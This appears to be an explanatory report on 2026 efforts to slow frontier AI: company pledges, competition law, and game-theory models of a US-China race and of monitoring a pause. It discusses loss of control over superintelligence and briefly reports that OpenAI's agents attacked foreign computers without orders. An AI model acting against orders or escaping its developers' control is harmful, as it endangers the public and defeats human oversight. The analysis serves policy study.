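In late September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, the chipmaker Nvidia and Musk's company signed a voluntary accord with the White House on controlling advanced AI. The signatories met officials on 3 December and set deadlines. CNA (2026) reports that by 31 December each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for checking that its models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

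These steps are cheap for companies of this size, and outsiders will be able to see whether each has named an auditor, though judging the quality of the audit will be much harder. The accord's main advantage over earlier pledges is that it includes Meta and Musk's company. Mowshowitz names these two as companies that could meet a requirement for risk reports without taking it seriously, though he adds that the others could too.

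### The statements of 30 November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long, expensive stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes him as saying that no security incident had caused the delay. Anthropic wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend.

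The company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that would make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presented these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called the six-week pause "very substantial" because the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. The pause would use up about half of a three-month lead. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, which he said would offset part of the delay.

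A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that all developers accept limits on how far AI may surpass people, and raise the limits as safety methods improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards, beginning with the ability to monitor what its model was doing.

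They suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI said it would publish its progress on this measure even though the figures are commercially sensitive. However, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so a rival could not easily compare its figure with OpenAI's. Altman described the limits as "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

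OpenAI said that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. It had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

### Which steps need a partner

As of early December 2026, the companies' steps differ in whether they benefit the company that takes them even if rivals do not match them, and in how much of each step rivals can verify.

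| Step | Does it pay the company alone? | Can rivals check it? | Carried out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Probably, through recruitment and reputation | Partly, once METR publishes | Yes, according to Anthropic |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Probably, for the same reasons | Partly, if evaluators can publish | In part, according to Mowshowitz |
| OpenAI's September pause | Partly, through better security | No | Yes, according to OpenAI |
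| Auditors and board committees under the accord | Probably, since they cost little and please the government | Yes, but not the quality of their work | Due on 31 December and 31 January |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Partly, through better security | No | Under way, according to Anthropic |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No, only if matched | No | In force, according to Anthropic |
| Shared capability limits | No, only if matched | Not with the present measure | Proposal only |

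Anthropic is the main source of information about its own measures. METR could confirm the evaluators' access, but it had not commented when CNA published its October report. If OpenAI publishes its perplexity results as promised, rivals could examine them, but the results would not prove that OpenAI had stayed within a limit.

The measures that rivals can check most easily require little sacrifice and are probably worth taking even if no one else does. The 14-day wait and the capability limits benefit a company only if its rivals do the same, and rivals cannot yet verify either. A company that adopts them without verification has to trust its rivals' character or accept the loss if they do not follow. The part of the delay spent protecting a valuable model from thieves makes commercial sense whatever rivals do, but the part spent on alignment may mostly benefit other people.

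### Whether the pledges are cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can hold the speaker to it. Tech Trenches applies the term to Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see training begin, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to end the delay. The newsletter also notes that the company released two new models on 9 November and went public on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei's essay. The share price rose about 7 per cent on the day of the essay. An index provider was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, so the rise does not show what investors thought of the delay.

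The newsletter also contains evidence against its own view. Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale, filed on 26 October, had disclosed a delay of more than a month, and Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did move its schedule. The law punishes false statements in a prospectus, which gave outsiders a reason to believe in the delay that an essay alone would not have given them. It did not enable them to check the dates or what Anthropic did with the time.

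Even a true announcement may reveal little about a company's intentions. Andrew Kydd treated Soviet concessions as informative only if an untrustworthy party would have been unlikely to make them. Protecting models from theft does not meet this test, because a company that cared only about profit would do it too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even a firm that intends to race earns more if its rival slows down, so it has a reason to announce restraint.

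The cheap-talk view explains the evaluators less well. Anthropic has given six outsiders access to its internal systems and the right to publish criticism, and withdrawing either would attract attention. This makes some kinds of cheating riskier, though it does not commit the company to a slower pace.

### Competition law

American law makes it risky for the companies to agree on restraint, check compliance and punish breaches, as the theory of repeated games recommends. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they automatically condemn some kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause could be treated this way because it is in form an agreement not to develop or release products.

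Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. The legal risk is small if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, but much higher if they sign an agreement with each other. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor. This is easier to defend, although one developer's failed test would still hold back another's product.

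The terms that would make a pause work, such as notification, verification and consequences for leaving, are also evidence of an illegal agreement. Safety may not be an adequate defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competitive bidding would lower the quality of their work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of triple damages, and years of litigation even if the company eventually won.

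This pushes the companies towards tacit cooperation. Each can publicly announce a step and hope that the others copy it, as soldiers did when they fired at the same harmless spot every evening. But unlike the soldiers, who could see where the shells landed, an AI company cannot see whether a rival has started a training run.

OpenAI seems less worried about the law. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said in September that it had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, and that collective safety mattered more than getting an exemption. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reports this and a proposal by two senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, for a limited exemption for sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. An agreement to slow development would go well beyond sharing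 data, so companies that wanted one would still face the problem Felstead describes.

### Amodei's law and the charge of capture

Amodei argues that voluntary measures are not enough, because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public, and that only a law can make every company comply. His proposed law would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators at every frontier company. It would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, and would let a regulator block models whose safeguards were inadequate for their capabilities.

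A legal penalty, which was Hobbes's solution, makes restraint the better choice for a company whether or not it trusts its rivals. Felstead adds that it would largely remove the competition-law problem, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Fudenberg and Koh's model provides a further argument for Amodei's position. In the model, firms that count only their own lost profits race when the danger to them is small, even if the danger to everyone else is large. A law could change that, but letting the firms watch each other more closely would not.

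The model only partly supports Amodei's claim. If the companies believed a disaster was likely enough, they would slow down for their own sake. The claim is strongest if at least one capable company thinks the risk is low, which seems to be the case.

In 2025, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes its industry's rules to keep competitors out. In 2026 he said a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers. He predicted that it would create long queues for approval and "handicap the U.S. relative to China" (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, likewise argues that heavier regulation would probably entrench Anthropic.

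The compliance threshold in Amodei's plan fits this charge better than the waiting period does. Only frontier companies would have to comply, so a small firm would be exempt until it became a serious competitor, and would then need the lawyers and auditors that Anthropic already has. The waiting period would mainly restrict whichever company had the most capable model, so a leader that only wanted to stay ahead would have little reason to want it. The economist Alex Tabarrok, cited by UA.News, also thinks that capture usually happens slowly and in private, whereas companies and politicians are arguing about AI rules in public. However, a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in private leaked in October, and an Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise it.

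Anthropic could profit from a law that also made the public safer, so its motive does not show whether the law is a good idea. The accusation that it is acting out of self-interest matters more for whether its rivals will support a law. A company that expects the rules to help Anthropic more than itself has a reason to oppose them, even if it would gain from a slower race. In its November statement, OpenAI asked for common standards but did not explain what the government should do or what would happen to a company that ignored them.

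Kitson reported in September that Congress was unlikely to pass AI rules before the end of the year. Sacks's objection about China would apply to any American law, and an agreement that restrained only American companies would not answer it either.

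## The United States and China on advanced AI

People who oppose restraint because of China worry most about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, since a country that controlled it might be able to overpower all the others. Those who favour restraint worry that nobody could control it.

The two camps also disagree about whether the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, which writers on AI usually call a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country would go ahead even if it were sure the other had stopped.

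### A race or a trust dilemma

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of the race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster and every team gets nothing.

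Suppose two teams each regard the other's success as no better than a disaster, and capability can vary as much as safety can. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both teams know both capabilities, it rises to 67 per cent, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. When the teams mind losing only half as much, the chance falls to zero if neither knows and 42 per cent if both do.

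This result suggests that openness might not calm a race. Inspectors who check that a rival has stopped might also learn how close it is to advanced AI, and if the agreement then collapsed, both sides might race harder. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, so the model does not show whether openness would help them keep one.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence makes sense only if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that such an advantage would make even winning dangerous. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. A system that could defeat any army could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it, and they would probably have had little time to learn to control it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could seize power at home. *Superintelligence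 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 for each side if both hold back and 1 if both race. A side that races alone gets 2, and the side that held back gets 0. With these numbers, a government should hold back if it thinks the other is at least 11 per cent likely to do the same. They conclude that verification could be good enough even if it is far from perfect.

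The 11 per cent figure depends on how much better mutual restraint is than racing alone, which advocates of racing dispute. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Two rational governments may still race, because racing is the rational reply to a rival that races, and each may expect the other to do so. Showing each other that they are rational may therefore not be enough, contrary to what Katzke and Futerman suggest.

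The difficulty shows in their own example, where the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. It would hold back if it put the chance of China building it below 10 per cent.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) move from one game to the other by starting with the payoffs as advocates of racing see them and changing one payoff at a time. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most capable people at every mental task.) The last column shows the minimum probability a government must assign to the other holding back for it to be worthwhile to do the same.

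| Argument added | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No probability is enough |
| A race is more dangerous than its advocates think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | No probability is enough |
| The winner may not be able to dominate the loser | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100%, and then only a tie |
| Cooperation and deterrence would reduce the dangers | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |

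They say that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers. They doubt that a winner could dominate, because the loser might be only slightly behind and could steal the winner's models or sabotage its data centres. The last step of their argument is the weakest. They raise the value of mutual restraint because cooperation would make AI safer, but whether the two governments can cooperate is the question at issue.

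Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed the deterrence in the last step. They think each country could threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such a threat could work only for a time, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let a country do without huge data centres, which are the easiest targets. A country might also bomb a data centre by mistake and start a war.

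### How bad losing control would have to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how costly a loss of control must be before a pause serves each country's own interest. In their model, two countries each choose once whether to race or pause. A safe win is worth 1, and four variables describe the rest of the situation:

- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability.
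- W is the winner's advantage. At 0 the loser does as well as the winner, and at 1 the winner takes everything.
- C is the cost of losing control, which falls on both countries.
- σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When it is high, the stronger country is less sure to win.

Racing speeds a country up, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. Pausing slows it down but removes that risk. Roussel and colleagues chose 15 per cent after looking at surveys of experts. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale. Typical forecasts of human extinction are lower, around 5 per cent.

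A country that "pauses" in this model can still win, but more slowly and safely. If two equal countries both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win. A real ban would leave both without superintelligence, so it could be less attractive than the model implies.

Let s be the chance that a racing winner keeps control, which is 0.85, and let B be (1 − s)/σ. For two equal countries, pausing is the better reply to a rival that pauses if

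C ≥ W(1 − e⁻ᴮ)/(2(1 − s)) − 1,

and the better reply to a rival that races if

C ≥ sW(eᴮ − 1)/(2(1 − s)) − 1.

If the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. The next table shows the model's results for several costs.

| Cost of losing control (a safe win = 1) | Best reply if the rival pauses | Best reply if the rival races | Lowest probability of a rival pausing at which to pause |
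|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Race | Race | No probability is enough |
| 2 | Pause | Race | 79% |
| 3 | Pause | Race | 48% |
| 5 | Pause | Race | 20% |
| 8 | Pause | Race | 3% |
| 10 | Pause | Pause | No belief needed |

Roussel and colleagues call the outcome Preemption when the cost is below 1.6, because both countries race whatever they believe about each other. They call it Safe Harmony when the cost is above 8.9, where each country pauses for its own sake. Trust lies between the two, where both countries gain if both pause, but each needs some confidence in the other. At a cost of 3, pausing together is worth 0.5 to each country and racing together is worth slightly less than zero, but a country that puts the chance of its rival pausing at 40 per cent should still race.

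The fourth outcome, Subversion, requires unequal countries. Suppose the leader is far enough ahead to win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice. If the harm from losing control is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the other does, since it will probably win anyway. The weaker country races because it sees this as its only chance to win. More trust would not help, because the weaker country would race even if it were certain that the leader had paused.

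The thresholds depend heavily on the assumptions. If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the thresholds fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. If σ is 0.2, they fall to 0.8 and 2.2, because a country that cannot tell who will win gains less by rushing.

The relevant harm is the harm that governments perceive, which Roussel and colleagues think is rising. They cite statements by AI scientists, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future. This is weak evidence of the US government's view and almost no evidence of the Chinese government's. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence.

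### How long a pause could last

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma and asks how long two countries could keep an agreement to pause. In the scenario, one country is six months ahead, and both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. If the follower secretly restarts on the first day, it needs twelve months to reach the leader's frozen level, rather than six, because most of its progress had come from copying the leader and there is less to copy as it catches up. The leader therefore has twelve months to discover the violation and restart.

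This response window shrinks even if both countries keep their promises. Gan assumes that computing power continues to double every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. After a year of compliance the follower would need 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years 5.7 months. The gap between the two countries' AI systems stays the same throughout, so someone tracking only that gap would not see the window shrinking.

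In Gan's example, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country and an open race is worth 1. A breakout that the other side fails to answer in time is worth 3.2, and waiting while the other side advances is worth 0.6. A country that breaks out and is too slow to escape discovery ends up in the open race. If q is the chance of discovery within the response window, cheating does not pay when

q + 3.2(1 − q) ≤ 2.5,

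so q must be at least 32 per cent. The rate of monitoring needed to reach this figure rises as the window gets shorter.

Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement and will pay no more than that for monitoring, so the agreement can hold only while deterring a secret breakout costs no more than 1.5. At the price Gan assumes, this requires a response window of at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months.

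| Months into the pause | Response window, in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the agreement after that cost (open race = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can hold until month 31.8. By then, too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheat to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries cannot agree even at the start. If the leader needs two months to restart after discovering a breakout, the agreement holds only until month 10.9, eight months less than it otherwise would.

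The countries could also extend the agreement by promising to do the same safety research and letting each other check it. This makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both, and Gan estimates that it could then last until month 25.5. A cap on new chips should also help, since growth in computing power shortens the window in the model.

More evenly matched rivals have less time. A follower six months behind, but with as much computing power as the leader, would catch up in 4.4 months. Such rivals could never start an agreement if monitoring cost as much as assumed, but they could if it cost half as much.

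Monitoring that is just enough to deter a breakout offers little protection if one happens anyway. A country that cheated would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Even if both countries spent their entire gain on monitoring at the start of the pause, about half of all breakouts would succeed. The method works only if each government has judged the other's payoffs correctly.

Even with monitoring, each country needs some confidence that the other will comply. Enough monitoring turns Gan's prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each country does best to comply if it expects the other to comply, and to break out if it expects the other to break out. With the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating, a country would have to be certain that the other was complying. If both spent their whole gain from cooperation on monitoring at the start, each would still need to think compliance at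 least 36 per cent likely.

Very high risk can also undermine an agreement. Gan's main example uses lower risks than the scenario it is based on, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. At that level of risk, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. By month 6.1, safety research would have made a race safe enough for the threat to be credible, and the agreement could then hold until month 10.4.

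The papers by Gan and by Roussel and colleagues are both preprints, and their most important numbers are assumptions. Gan does not present month 18.9 as a forecast, and no evidence supports the chosen price of monitoring or the value that governments place on control. The model's more useful result is that a pause can become harder to enforce while both sides are honouring it. This is a problem for longer pauses, such as the one from 2035 to 2040 in a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

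### Checking an agreement

Under the AI Futures Project's plan, each country would declare its computing power. Inspectors would count the chips and audit the data centres, and developers would train models only at audited sites. Katzke and Futerman also suggest outside auditors, protection for whistleblowers and controls built into the chips.

Inspectors can compare a declared total of chips with factory output and sales records. The declaration is easiest to check when a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips and know who bought them. Smuggled chips do not appear in those records, and the United States would know less about chips that China makes for itself. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November that China was building its own "chip stack", although he thought it was many years behind.

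Satellite images can reveal a large data centre by its size and power supply, but not whether it is training a new model or serving customers, since the same chips can do both. Inspectors could learn more from the operator's records. Katzke and Futerman accept that verification would become harder if developers could spread training over many small sites, or if better algorithms let them use fewer chips. A country could also avoid most of the training by stealing a finished model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that AI companies cannot yet prevent theft by the most capable governments.

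Hardware guarantees would build verification into the chip, which might record the work it did or be unable to join a large cluster without permission. In principle, a country could then prove that it was keeping to a limit without showing anyone its models. But older chips would lack the feature, and a chip's owner has plenty of time to tamper with it unobserved. China and the United States might also each suspect that the other's chips did more than their makers admitted.

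| Method | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declared chips | Whether each side's stock fits production and sales records | Smuggled chips and secret production |
| Satellites | Large new data centres | The work going on inside them |
| Data-centre inspection | The number of chips on a site and the operator's records of their use | Undeclared, small or foreign sites, and stolen models |
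| Hardware guarantees | The kind of work a chip is doing | Older chips and tampering |

Inspectors may also learn secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Katzke and Futerman think this would be manageable if each country kept the computers that train its most advanced models separate from those its armed forces use. Keeping them separate would be difficult if the armed forces wanted to use the same models.

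### Two summits in 2026

The two governments have not agreed to any of these checks. Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September, and the White House gave the American account of the results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to that account, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the countries had set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to create a channel to communicate about AI incidents.

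According to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". A Chinese spokesperson quoted in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan said that China respected the American side's wording, but did not say that China would use it too. The name matters little, but the difference shows that the United States may report an agreement that China does not fully confirm.

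Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. It also reports Xi's statement at the White House that AI must always remain under human control. After the summit, according to Al Bayan, Trump told journalists that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier description of China's position. He added that the leaders had not spent much time on the subject.

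Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to raise through the channel or what each side would tell the other. The channel could be valuable to both. If an AI system attacked foreign computers without orders, as OpenAI's agents did in July, its government would want to explain this before the victim retaliated. The victim would have to decide whether to believe the explanation, since a government that had ordered the attack could say the same thing. Logs or access to the system would make the explanation more credible, but neither government has promised to provide them.

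Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent described an agreement on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He said this had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

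China's published account is broader and vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the countries should work together to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". The words Rediff quotes are compatible with Bessent's account, but they do not mention military operations, so they do not confirm the specific promise he described.

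TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored. They have not defined what counts as a major operation or said how much a human must do. An officer who takes two seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved but may not be making the decision.

No leader wants a machine to start a war, so each government has its own reasons to keep this promise. On that reading, the promise rests on what each side gains by keeping it and needs no inspectors. It would be harder to keep if automatic weapons reacted much faster than people. Each side might then fear losing the first minutes of a war while waiting for a human to decide, and neither could see whether the other still had a human making the decision.

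### Chip controls and the American lead

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened its controls on advanced chips. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the new rule increases scrutiny of exports to several countries and restricts Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips and servers. Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power in foreign data centres without importing the chips. Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip available to China under licence, though Bessent said China had ordered few.

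The controls could make an agreement easier to enforce. In Gan's model, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens the initial response window from 12 to 13.5 months. Closing foreign data centres to Chinese customers would also leave inspectors with fewer places to check.

A larger American lead could also make China less willing to agree. In Gan's model, if the leader expected to win 55 per cent of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower would gain less from restraint and the agreement would hold only until month 10.8. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a country that falls far behind may race even when the leader pauses. China blames its disadvantage partly on American controls, and a pause would make that disadvantage permanent, so China could reasonably ask for access to chips in return. But those chips would shorten the time the United States had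 to respond to a breakout.

Neither government announced a limit on the pace of AI development at either summit. Weeks before the September meeting, Trump had asked American companies not to slow down, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. After Shenzhen, he said he and Xi both wanted regulations, but gave no details that would bind either country. In his reported remarks, Xi called for human control and cooperation on security but did not offer to slow Chinese development.

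In Gan's example, the leader could stop alone for almost twelve months before the follower caught up. This partly counters the claim that any American restraint would hand the lead to China. But a pause that long would use up the whole lead, which Trump wants to keep.

Trump may also see little reason to take that risk. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. A government that holds this view expects little harm from losing control of AI. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, it would race even if it were certain that China had stopped, so better inspections would not change its choice. Xi's words suggest more concern, but they are weak evidence of what he would give up, since a country that is behind gains from persuading the leading country to slow down.
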